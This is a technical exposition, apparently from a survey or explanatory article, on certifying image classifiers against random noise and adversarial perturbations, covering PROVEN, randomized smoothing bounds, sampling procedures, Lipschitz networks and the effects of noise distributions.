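The sum of the pixels' individual chances of leaving the ball is an upper limit on the last term, whether or not the noise is independent across pixels. To keep this sum below 10⁻⁴ for 784 pixels, each pixel's chance of leaving must be at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, so ε must be about 5.3 standard deviations. For the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, ε must be about 5.5 standard deviations. Larger images need only slightly larger balls because Gaussian tails shrink so quickly.

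At the published radius for the arctan network, where σ = ε/3, the repaired formula guarantees an unchanged prediction on only about 12% of draws. The true percentage is almost certainly much higher, because a typical draw has only about two pixels outside the ball, and they are usually only slightly outside it.

One can recover a 99.99% guarantee by accepting less noise. Splitting the permitted 0.01% equally between leaving the ball and crossing zero, and again interpolating in the published averages, gives a standard deviation of about 10 grey levels, compared with 17 for the published radius. The worst-case certificate needs the same allowance for noise that leaves its ball, and then covers a standard deviation of only about 1.8 grey levels. PROVEN therefore keeps its relative gain, covering roughly 5.6 times as much noise as the worst-case certificate, although it covers about 40% less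 than the published radius implies.

### Symmetry and the mean

Weng and colleagues use symmetry for one step. The linear bound fails when the sum is very low, but they apply Hoeffding's inequality to the probability that the sum is very high. If each pixel's noise is symmetric and independent, the sum is symmetric too, so the two probabilities are equal.

The step is unnecessary. If noise with an average of zero is independent and bounded, the same noise with its sign reversed also has these properties. Hoeffding's inequality therefore limits low sums just as it limits high ones. Suppose that each pixel rises by 0.1 with a probability of one quarter and otherwise falls by 0.033. This noise is lopsided, but its average is zero and it never exceeds 0.1, so the limit of 8 × 10⁻¹² still holds for the classifier with 784 equal weights. Weng and colleagues list non-symmetric noise as future work,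 yet their formula already covers it whenever the average noise is zero. (Theorem 3.1 also lists an average equal to the original image among its conditions, but its proof never uses it.)

If the average noisy image is some other known image m, one can replace μ with the linear bound's value at m. Suppose that the i-th pixel varies within an interval of width vᵢ and that the ball contains all the noisy images. Then

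violation probability ≤ exp( −2(A·m + d)² / ΣAᵢ²vᵢ² ), provided that A·m + d is positive.

A mistake about the noise's average can be serious. Most of an MNIST image is pure black, and a stored pixel can't be darker than black. If software adds uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to a black pixel and clips negative results to zero, the pixel brightens by 0.025 on average. If 600 of the 784 pixels are black and brightening lowers the linear bound, the bound's average falls from 1 to 0.25. Hoeffding's limit is then 2.4% with the correct average and the black pixels' narrower range, but overlooking the clipping would give 8 × 10⁻¹².

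If the average noise at each pixel is known only to within b, one can subtract the most harmful shift, b‖A‖₁, from μ and apply the formula to the remaining fluctuation. The ball must then be large enough to contain both the shift and the fluctuation. In the example with 784 weights, an allowance of 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, reduces μ to 0.61 and raises the limit at ε = 0.1 to 8 × 10⁻⁵. The same method handles a brightness change of limited size by assuming the worst case for the part of the disturbance that all pixels share and applying probability only to the rest.

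### Real disturbances

PROVEN does not always need the full noise distribution. Hoeffding's formula requires only that the noise be independent across pixels, with a known average and a known limit on how far each pixel can move. Convolution requires the full distribution of each pixel's noise, and the Gaussian formula requires the covariance matrix.

| Disturbance | Independent between pixels? | Known limit? | Averages to the original image? |
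|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest grey level | Roughly, in textured areas | Yes, half a level | Roughly, in textured areas |
| Shot noise, from the random arrival of light | Yes | No | Yes, except near black or white |
| Blur | No | Depends on the image | No |
| Sensor drift | Usually not | Only after calibration | Usually not |
| Change of lighting | No | Only in a controlled setting | No |

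Rounding error has a definite limit, but treating it as random is a modelling choice, because rounding the same image twice gives the same result. The error is also identical for every pixel in an area of uniform grey. For example, if the background has a grey level of 101 and software rounds to the nearest multiple of 8, every background pixel rises by 3. Dithering breaks up such patterns by varying the rounding from pixel to pixel.

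Shot noise is the best match in the table for the Gaussian formula. Brighter pixels receive more of it, which a diagonal covariance matrix with unequal entries can represent. Blur is a poor match because it averages each pixel with its neighbours, which changes the image the same way every time. If the strength of the blur is known, it makes more sense to blur the image first and certify the result against any remaining randomness.

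Checking independence is harder than finding a limit or an average. Photographing a still scene repeatedly gives an estimate of the correlation between any two pixels, but detecting a correlation of 0.01 in a single pair takes tens of thousands of photographs. Measuring the variance of the whole image's average brightness is easier. If every pair of pixels in an MNIST-sized image had a correlation of 0.01, that variance would be almost nine times as large as with independent noise. This test can detect a brightness change shared across the image, but it could miss other patterns of dependence.

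### Assumptions about the noise or about the network

Weng and colleagues defended their approach in the preprint by arguing that existing analyses of random noise needed "unverifiable or unrealistic assumptions on the classifier models and decision boundaries". A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's answer changes. They were referring to two papers, and their objection fits one much better than the other.

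Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, calculated how large random noise must be to change a classifier's answer with a given probability. For a linear classifier with weights w and uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball, they proved that the noise must be about ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times the distance to the nearest misclassified input, up to constants that depend on the chosen probability. PROVEN's gain formula contains the same ratio. If the weights point in a random direction, the ratio is about 0.8√n for n-dimensional inputs, or 22 for MNIST.

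To extend this to neural networks, Franceschi and colleagues assumed that the decision boundary is "locally approximately flat", meaning that it lies between two parallel planes near the boundary point closest to the image. PROVEN instead uses a linear bound that has been proved, so nobody has to inspect the boundary of a network with thousands of inputs.

Franceschi and colleagues offered evidence for their assumption. They plotted two-dimensional slices of an ImageNet classifier's boundary along random directions and found them nearly flat. On 200 ImageNet images, their estimate closely matched the amount of uniform noise that changed the label given by VGG-19, a 19-layer network, on 1.5% of draws. They also predicted how coarsely one could round an image before VGG-19's label changed, and tested the prediction with dithering on 8,000 images. Most images kept their label with only 3 bits,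 or eight levels. These results support the estimate for typical images at fairly high failure rates, but give little information about failures that happen once in 10,000 draws.

Two further obstacles make it hard to use the estimate as a certificate. For uniform noise, the theorem contains constants with no stated values, so Franceschi and colleagues fitted one, 0.72, to a linear digit classifier and reused it for VGG-19. They also needed the distance to the nearest misclassified image, which they estimated with an attack. An attack may miss that image and overestimate the distance, making the network look more robust than it is. The Gaussian version has explicit constants, but it still requires both the distance and the flat boundary.

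Franceschi and colleagues built on *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), which required a limit on the boundary's curvature instead. Under that condition, random noise has to be about √n times as large as an adversarial perturbation to change the answer. The same analysis covers an intermediate case, in which an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within a randomly chosen set of m directions. The factor is then √(n/m), which is only 10 when the attacker has 1% of the directions, however many pixels the image has. So noise that is mostly random can still be dangerous if an attacker controls a small part of it.

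The second paper that Weng and colleagues criticised is *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018). It makes no assumption about the classifier or its decision boundary, but it assumes that the images come from a smooth generative model. Such a model is a function that turns a list of Gaussian random numbers into an image, and it is smooth if a small change to the numbers makes only a limited change to the image. If the image changes by at most L times as much as the numbers do, and no class contains more than half of the images, then for any classifier, a perturbation of size 2L is enough to change the answer on more than 80% of images.

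Weng and colleagues objected that the smoothness constant in Fawzi and colleagues' theorem could be arbitrarily large. A more basic obstacle is that the theorem gives upper limits on robustness, while a certificate needs a lower limit. The theorem therefore could not certify a prediction even if the constant were known exactly.

PROVEN avoids assumptions about the shape of the boundary, but its assumptions about the noise can also be hard to check. Anderson and Sojoudi criticised these assumptions in two papers from October 2020. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* pointed out that PROVEN requires the noise to lie inside a norm ball and to be either Gaussian or independent from one input to the next. *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* more broadly criticised a group of methods, including PROVEN, for restricting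 either the structure of the network or the distribution of the input.

PROVEN works with many activation functions and with convolutional networks, as Anderson and Sojoudi acknowledge in the first paper, so only the complaint about the input distribution applies to it. That restriction comes from the formulas for evaluating Theorem 3.1. The theorem itself holds for any distribution inside the ball, including one in which a single coin toss brightens or darkens a whole image, but PROVEN lacked a way to compute the probability for such noise. Anderson and Sojoudi estimate this probability from random samples, so they do not need independence, but they still need a known or well-modelled distribution.

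## How randomized smoothing turns added noise into a guaranteed radius

PROVEN's guarantee holds only for noise of a known kind, and real noise often has unknown properties. In randomized smoothing the defender generates the noise, so there is no doubt about its distribution. In the version that Cohen and colleagues analysed, the defender adds independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every number in the image. If f is the base classifier, the smoothed classifier g is

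g(x) = the class c with the largest Pr[ f(x + η) = c ], where η ∼ N(0, σ²I).

The base classifier can be any function, because the defender needs only its answers and not its weights or architecture.

A tiny change δ to the image can completely change f's answer, but it can't change the vote shares much if δ is small compared with σ. In that case, the noisy copies of x and x + δ come from two Gaussian distributions that almost coincide. Lecuyer et al., Li et al. and Cohen et al. measure this overlap in different ways and use it to calculate how far the image can move before another class could take the lead.

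### A bound from differential privacy

Lecuyer and colleagues took their proof from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a database without revealing anyone's record. This method adds enough noise that changing one record barely changes the distribution of the published results. PixelDP treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records.

Let X = x + η be a noisy copy of the original image and Y = x + δ + η a noisy copy of the perturbed one. A privacy guarantee with parameters β and γ means that, for any set S of outcomes,

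Pr[ X leads to an outcome in S ] ≤ e^β · Pr[ Y leads to an outcome in S ] + γ,

and that the same holds with X and Y exchanged. Further processing of the noisy data can't weaken such a guarantee. It therefore still holds after the data has passed through a network of any size, and the proof needs no information about the network.

Applying the inequality to the leading class shows that its vote share at x + δ is at least (p_A − γ)/e^β. Applying it to a rival with vote share p_B shows that the rival's share there is at most e^β·p_B + γ. The leading class therefore stays ahead if

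p_A > e^(2β)·p_B + (1 + e^β)·γ.

Suppose p_A = 0.99, p_B = 0.01 and β = 1. The condition then holds for any γ below 0.246. By a standard result for β ≤ 1, Gaussian noise gives the privacy guarantee when σ = ‖δ‖·√(2 ln(1.25/γ))/β. With σ = 0.5 and γ just below 0.246, the certified ℓ2 radius is about 0.28.

This calculation follows the restatement by Cohen and colleagues, who apply the inequality to votes instead of average scores. Lecuyer and colleagues also allowed adding the noise after the network's first layers, as long as training limits how much those layers can magnify a change to the image. Another variant adds the noise in a separate autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, placed in front of an unmodified classifier. PixelDP was the first certified defence to work on ImageNet, but its radii were small. Because β is at most 1, the radius is at most 0.57σ, even if every noisy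 copy gets the same answer.

### A tighter bound from Rényi divergence

Li and colleagues replaced the privacy parameters with Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For vote shares qᵢ and pᵢ it is

D(Q‖P) = ln( Σ qᵢ^λ · pᵢ^(1−λ) ) / (λ − 1),

where the order λ can be any number above 1. (The paper calls it α, which here means the sampling error.)

For two Gaussian clouds whose centres are ‖δ‖ apart, the divergence is λ‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Running both clouds through the same classifier can't increase it, so the vote shares at x and x + δ differ by at most this amount. Li and colleagues then worked out how much the vote shares must differ before a rival can take the lead. The smallest change that removes the lead brings the top two classes to a tie, and the divergence this requires is

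−ln( 1 − p_A − p_B + 2M ), where M = [ ½(p_A^(1−λ) + p_B^(1−λ)) ]^(1/(1−λ)).

As long as λ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) is below this value, the prediction can't change. One solves for ‖δ‖ and picks the λ that gives the largest radius. For p_A = 0.99, p_B = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the best λ is about 1.4 and the radius is 0.95, more than three times PixelDP's. (Cohen and colleagues reproduce this formula in an appendix with a misprint in the last exponent.)

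### The worst base classifier is a half-space

Of all the base classifiers that give the leading class a vote share of p_A at x, Cohen and colleagues found the one that gives it the smallest vote share at x + δ. If the leading class still wins at x + δ with this worst-case classifier, it wins with every other classifier in that set. The argument for two classes, A and B, is as follows.

1. Fix a perturbation δ. A base classifier divides the space of images into a region where it answers A and a region where it answers B. A's vote share at x is the probability that X falls in A's region, and its vote share at x + δ is the probability that Y does.
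2. At any point z, the density of Y divided by the density of X equals a constant times exp(δ·z/σ²). This ratio rises in the direction of δ and stays the same along any plane perpendicular to δ.
3. The worst classifier answers A where the ratio is lowest, which is everywhere on one side of a plane perpendicular to δ. Any other region with the same probability under X must swap some low-ratio points for high-ratio ones, which can only raise its probability under Y. This is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart.
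4. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. For A's region to have probability p_A under X, the plane must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.
5. The perturbation moves the centre of the cloud straight towards the plane by ‖δ‖. A's vote share at x + δ is therefore at least Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).
6. This is more than one half as long as the centre has not reached the plane.

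The certified radius is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

If p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. Step 5 also implies that the leading class keeps at least 91% of the votes after a perturbation of size 0.5, which is inside the ball.

Franceschi and colleagues had to assume that a network's decision boundary is nearly flat. In randomized smoothing, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape.

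The three formulas give these ℓ2 radii for two classes and σ = 0.5:

| Vote share p_A | Lecuyer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.118 | 0.337 | 0.421 |
| 0.99 | 0.277 | 0.954 | 1.163 |
| 0.999 | 0.284 | 1.288 | 1.545 |

### More than two classes

With more classes, a rival needs only to overtake the leading class, not to win half of the votes. The proof puts A's region behind one plane and the strongest rival's region behind another plane on the far side. A perturbation then lowers A's share and raises the rival's at the same time. The radius is

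R = (σ/2)·( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

If there are only two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the multi-class formula reduces to the earlier one. If the remaining votes are split among several classes, the multi-class formula can give a much larger radius. For example, when the top class has 60% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, it gives a radius of 0.77σ, compared with 0.25σ from the two-class formula. Cohen and colleagues used the two-class formula in their experiments because they observed that one other class usually received most of the remaining votes.

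### What "tight" means

Theorem 2 of the same paper proves that R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed without further information about the base classifier. For every perturbation δ larger than R, some base classifier has exactly the observed vote shares at x but makes g change its prediction at x + δ. That classifier is the half-space from the proof, with its boundary perpendicular to δ.

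The theorem does not imply that the actual network is vulnerable just beyond R. Each direction has its own worst half-space, and one network can't match all of them. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a single input and σ = 1. The base classifier outputs B for inputs between −0.61 and 0.61, and A everywhere else. At zero, A has 54% of the votes, so the certified radius is only 0.1. Moving away from zero in either direction increases A's share, so the smoothed classifier outputs A everywhere and its true radius is infinite.

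For a two-class linear classifier, by contrast, the certified radius is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. Smoothing doesn't change such a classifier, because a Gaussian centred on an input always has more than half of its probability on that input's side of the boundary.

### Estimating the vote share

Cohen and colleagues estimate p_A with a procedure called CERTIFY:

1. Run 100 noisy copies of the image through the base classifier and note which class gets the most votes.
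2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p_A that is too high with a probability of at most α.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second sample has to be fresh because the class that leads a sample tends to have a higher vote share in that sample than its true share. If two classes each had a true share of one half, choosing the leader and calculating its bound from the same sample would double the probability of an error. A wrong guess in the first step usually just leads to an abstention, because a class that isn't the true leader rarely gets a lower bound above one half.

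The bound in step 3 comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval, which inverts the binomial distribution to find the vote share at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with probability α. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for the leading class and α = 0.001, the lower bound is about 0.989. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.14, compared with 1.16 if p_A were known to be 0.99.

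Sample size matters more when the votes are nearly unanimous. If the true vote share is p, the probability that all n copies agree is pⁿ, so after n unanimous votes the lower bound on p is α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies, this bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ. This is the largest radius any image can get from a sample of this size, even if the base classifier gives the same answer to every input.

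| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Largest certified radius at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

Certifying a larger radius takes many more copies. A radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 unanimous copies (Cohen and colleagues give a rough figure of 100,000), and 5σ requires about 24 million.

Reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the maximum radius for 100,000 copies only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues also derived a correction for possible false certificates among their results. For a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images, it gives a lower bound of about 48%, which holds with 99.9% confidence.

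### Using the classifier under attack

A deployed system has only the image it receives, which an attacker may already have changed. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explain in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that the defender then certifies the received image. If the certified radius is R and the attacker moved the original by less than R, the original lies inside the certified ball, so the smoothed classifier gives both images the same class.

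When only a prediction is needed, Cohen and colleagues use a faster procedure, PREDICT. It counts the votes from noisy copies of the image and abstains unless the leading class is clearly ahead of the runner-up. With 100 copies, α = 0.001 and only two classes, the leading class needs at least 67 votes. On ImageNet, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. It abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies and on 1% when it used 10,000. The smoothed classifier misclassified most of the images on which PREDICT abstained with 100 copies.

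An attacker can try to make PREDICT abstain, even inside the certified ball. The theorem guarantees that the leading class stays ahead there, but its lead may be tiny near the edge. If a perturbation brings the vote close to a tie, PREDICT will abstain most of the time, though it will rarely give a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a minimum margin.

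### Training the base classifier

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier labels very noisy images correctly. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image typically has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, while the largest radius CERTIFY can return is 1.9. Ordinary training does not include images this noisy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the base classifier is trained only on clean images.

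Like Lecuyer and colleagues before them, Cohen and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the training images. They got the best results when the training noise had the same σ as the smoothing noise. Too little training noise seemed to hurt results more than too much.

The radius is proportional to σ, but stronger noise hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues argue that this trade-off gets easier at higher resolution. If an image has twice the width and height, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so the defender can double σ and certify twice the radius. However, a fixed change to every pixel also has twice the ℓ2 norm on the larger image, so the guarantee covers the same change per pixel as before.

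### Results on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, at three noise levels and certified 500 ImageNet images with each. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a radius at least as large as the one stated. Standard accuracy ignores the radius. These are the results for the best σ at each radius:

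| ℓ2 radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The paper's summary table pairs the radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.50 and a standard accuracy of 57%. This must be a mistake, since the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify at that noise level is 1.91. At radius 2.0, the appendix lists a certified accuracy of 0% for σ = 0.50 and 19% for σ = 1.00.

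No single classifier achieves all four results. The one with σ = 1.00 certifies 12% of images at a radius of 3.0 but only 38% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49% at 0.5 for the classifier with σ = 0.25. So a defender has to choose in advance which size of attack matters most.

The radii are also small for a whole image. A perturbation of norm 0.5, spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, changes each by a third of a grey level, and one of norm 3.0 changes each by about two levels. Still, in 2019 no other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet images.

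On CIFAR-10, smoothing certified more images than the strongest rival that Cohen and colleagues tested, at all but the smallest radii, when both used the same small residual network. With a 110-layer network, smoothing certified more images at every radius. It also beat CROWN's certificates for the seven-layer network from the PROVEN experiments. That comparison favoured smoothing, because its base classifier was a 20-layer residual network trained with noise, while the CROWN network was trained normally.

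Theorem 2 rules out a better formula based on vote shares alone, so later work has mostly tried to raise the vote shares. The methods Lin and colleagues list include training the base classifier on adversarial examples and MACER, a training method that directly maximises the certified radius. The base classifier can also be a denoiser, such as a diffusion model, followed by an ordinary classifier, because the theorem makes no assumption about how the base classifier turns the noisy image into an answer.

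In a 2026 comparison, Zargarbashi and colleagues used the standard method as a baseline and measured a certified accuracy of 56% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. They used a residual network, σ = 0.5 and 2,000 noisy copies per image. The result is close to the 2019 results for the same σ, which were 57% at radius zero and 46% at 0.5.

### The case for deterministic certificates

Critics of smoothing object that its guarantee is only probabilistic and that it needs thousands of runs of the network per image. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses an alternative that avoids both problems by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change to its input. If a two-class network outputs a score whose sign determines the class, and its Lipschitz constant is at most K, the prediction can't change within a distance |score|/K of the input.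 One run of the network gives both the prediction and this radius.

Smoothing, like LipNeXt, relies on a limit on how fast an output can change as the input changes. Cohen and colleagues note a later result showing that Φ⁻¹ of a vote share can't change by more than 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. The noise guarantees this limit for any base classifier, whereas LipNeXt has to build its limit into the network's architecture.

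The usual way to bound K is to multiply the constants of the layers, but the product can be far too large. If each of 50 layers has a constant of 1.1, the bound is 117, even if the network never magnifies a change in its input that much. Hu and colleagues therefore use orthogonal matrices, which preserve all distances and so have a constant of exactly 1. Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to be slow. LipNeXt updates them directly within the set of orthogonal matrices, using a fast approximation for small steps and periodically correcting the accumulated error.

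It also replaces convolutions with shifts that move some features to neighbouring positions. Hu and colleagues proved that shifts, with or without a change of sign, are the only convolutions that preserve all distances when there is a single channel and the image wraps around at its edges.

Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters. LipNeXt has versions with one to two billion, and on ImageNet it improved certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type.

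The objection to probabilistic guarantees is weaker than the objection to computing time, because α can be reduced so easily. At 110 seconds per image, certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take one graphics card about 64 days. Deterministic methods have been faster but less accurate. In the comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues, a deterministic method from 2023 certified 35% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.14 with a single run, while smoothing certified 56% with 2,000 runs. The networks were different, so not all of the gap is due to the method. LipNeXt's improvement is for a radius of 1, so it can't simply be added to the 35%.

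### Certifying with fewer samples

Much of the computation in smoothing goes toward certifying large radii. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.14 requires a vote share of only 61%, and a few thousand copies are easily enough to confirm this if the true share is 70%. Larger samples add little for many images. If 90% of the copies vote for the leading class, 1,000 copies give a certified radius of about 1.11σ and 100,000 copies give 1.26σ, so using a hundredth of the copies reduces the radius by 12%.

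Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed this relationship in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* and concluded that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples are enough, with minimal loss. This matters most for the models they studied, which take an image and a text prompt and write an answer, because each run is slow. To apply smoothing, they use a second model to sort the answers into classes such as "harmful" and "harmless", then count those labels as votes.

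If the second model mislabels a fraction e of the answers in each class, a measured vote share of q corresponds to a true share of (q − e)/(1 − 2e). For q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the true share is 0.944. Seferis and colleagues conclude that ignoring the mistakes is safe when e is below one half, because they only make the measured majority look smaller. This assumes that mistakes are equally common in both directions. If the second model labels a fifth of the harmful answers as harmless and never makes the opposite mistake, a true harmless share of 50% will appear as 60%, and the certificate for harmlessness could be wrong. The certificate would still be valid for the label that the second model gives.

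Lin and colleagues run the network once on the clean image, with no noisy copies, and approximate its response to noise by a linear function. From this they derive a probability distribution over vote shares and sample from it, which takes very little computation. They report savings of nearly a factor of ten in ordinary use and speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4. They claim that the method preserves the formal guarantee and give a theoretical argument for this.

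A lot depends on that argument, because the confidence interval covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution, not any difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour under noise. The linear approximation is meant for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 28.

Zargarbashi and colleagues weaken the guarantee, and state exactly how, instead of approximating the network. Their method, ProxC, replaces the certificate with a test that takes little compute, such as whether the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. They use a collection of unlabelled images to set the threshold so that at most a chosen share of future images pass the test even though an attacker has changed the prediction.

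With a limit of 5%, ProxC approved 56% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.14, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. These figures include images that the classifier labels incorrectly. The test takes one run of the network, but finding the majority label takes another 50, so the total falls from 2,000 runs to 51. A second version runs the full certificate whenever the one-run test rejects an image. It approved 72% of images but needed 829 runs on average.

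The 5% limit is an average over images, which is a much weaker guarantee than a 5% limit on sampling error for each image. ProxC could stay within its limit while wrongly approving nearly every attacked image of one rare class, so an attacker who can choose which images to attack could succeed far more than 5% of the time.

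## Why smoothing depends on the noise distribution chosen

In randomized smoothing, the defender generates the noise and so knows its distribution, unlike in PROVEN, where the distribution is uncertain. The defender still has to choose the distribution, and that choice determines which perturbations the certificate covers and how large they can be.

### Matching the noise to the norm

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm because its density depends only on the ℓ2 length of the noise vector. A shift of a given ℓ2 length therefore has the same effect in every direction.

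Laplace noise suits the ℓ1 norm. Its density at a noise vector z is proportional to exp(−‖z‖₁/λ), where λ sets the strength. Moving the image by δ changes ‖z‖₁ by at most ‖δ‖₁, so it multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most exp(‖δ‖₁/λ). The classes other than the leading one start with a combined vote share of 1 − p_A, and the prediction is safe while that share stays below one half. The certified ℓ1 radius is therefore

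R = λ · ln( 1 / (2(1 − p_A)) ).

Uniform noise between −λ and λ on each pixel also gives an ℓ1 certificate. The noisy copies fill a cube of side 2λ. Changing one pixel by r shifts the cube along one axis, moving a fraction r/(2λ) of it outside the original, so the leading class loses at most that fraction of the vote. Splitting the same ℓ1 change among several pixels moves no more of the cube outside. The certified radius is therefore R = 2λ(p_A − ½).

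The table gives the ℓ1 radius for each kind of noise, in multiples of the noise's standard deviation. (For Gaussian noise it equals the ℓ2 radius, because a change to a single pixel has the same size in both norms.)

| Vote share p_A | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| 0.999 | 1.73 | 3.09 | 4.39 |

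Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, found a recipe that covers all three. Take a region of images that has probability q under the noise, and find the fastest rate, s(q), at which a small shift can raise that probability. The rivals start at q = 1 − p_A and need to reach one half, so the attacker has to travel at least

R = ∫ dq / s(q), with q running from 1 − p_A to ½.

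For Laplace noise, s(q) is q/λ, and for uniform noise it is 1/(2λ) for every q. Substituting these into the integral gives the two formulas above, and the Gaussian rate gives σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For some distributions this method underestimates the radius. Yang and colleagues also have an exact method, but it works only for densities with a very symmetric shape, such as a ball or a cube, and generally produces a table of radii instead of a formula. For images the size of CIFAR-10's or larger, the two methods give almost the same radii.

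Yang and colleagues also worked out the best shape for the noise. If the noise is uniform over some shape, a small shift lowers the leading class's vote share by at most the fraction of the shape that the shift uncovers. For a given volume, the best shape is therefore the one that keeps this fraction smallest under the worst shift. This is the Wulff crystal, which physicists have studied since 1901 as the shape that minimises a crystal's surface energy. It is a cube for ℓ1 and a ball for ℓ2. For noise that isn't uniform, they proved a similar result only for images whose vote share is barely above one half. This agrees with the table, where uniform noise does better at 0.6 and worse at 0.99.

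In their experiments, uniform noise outperformed Laplace noise at every ℓ1 radius they listed. On ImageNet, uniform noise certified 49% of images at a radius of 1, compared with 40% for Laplace, and 25% compared with 14% at a radius of 4. A different training method raised the uniform result at radius 4 to 39%. Laplace noise gives larger radii when the vote is nearly unanimous, so these results suggest that adding more noise and accepting lower vote shares works better. For ℓ2, the other ball-shaped distributions performed about as well as the Gaussian but didn't beat it.

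### The difficulty with ℓ∞

Computer vision researchers often study attacks that may change every pixel by up to 8 or 16 grey levels, which is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm. Gaussian smoothing gives only a weak guarantee against such attacks. If all d numbers in an image change by ε, the ℓ2 norm of the change is ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers changes of only about a third of a grey level per pixel.

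The ℓ2 radius would have to be 12.2 to cover 8 grey levels on such a photograph. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius that can be certified is 3.81σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white.

Uniform noise gives a far smaller ℓ∞ radius than Gaussian noise, because changing every pixel at once shifts the cube along its diagonal, and even a small shift leaves half of the original cube outside the overlap. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) list the ℓ∞ radius for uniform noise in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*. With a vote share of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it comes to 0.002 grey levels on ImageNet, compared with 0.76 for Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation.

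The problem also affects another formula in the same list, for noise with a density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ). Its ℓ∞ radius is λ·ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))), which doesn't depend on d, but if λ stays fixed, the noise on each pixel grows in proportion to d. To certify 8 grey levels on ImageNet at a vote share of 0.99, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 700 on a scale where white is 1, compared with 5.2 for Gaussian noise.

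### Limits that apply to other noise

In February 2020, three groups independently published proofs that no clever choice of noise removes this difficulty.

In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) considered noise that is independent and has the same symmetric, continuous distribution on every pixel. Their proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all d pixels. Independent noise partly cancels, so it typically moves this sum by about σ√d, while an attacker who raises every pixel by ε moves it by εd. The attack therefore succeeds once ε exceeds some multiple of σ/√d. For a general ℓp norm with p above 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). With two classes and a vote share of 0.99, their ℓ∞ limit is 7.1σ/√d and Gaussian noise achieves 2.3σ/√d, so other noise of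 this type could certify a radius at most about three times as large.

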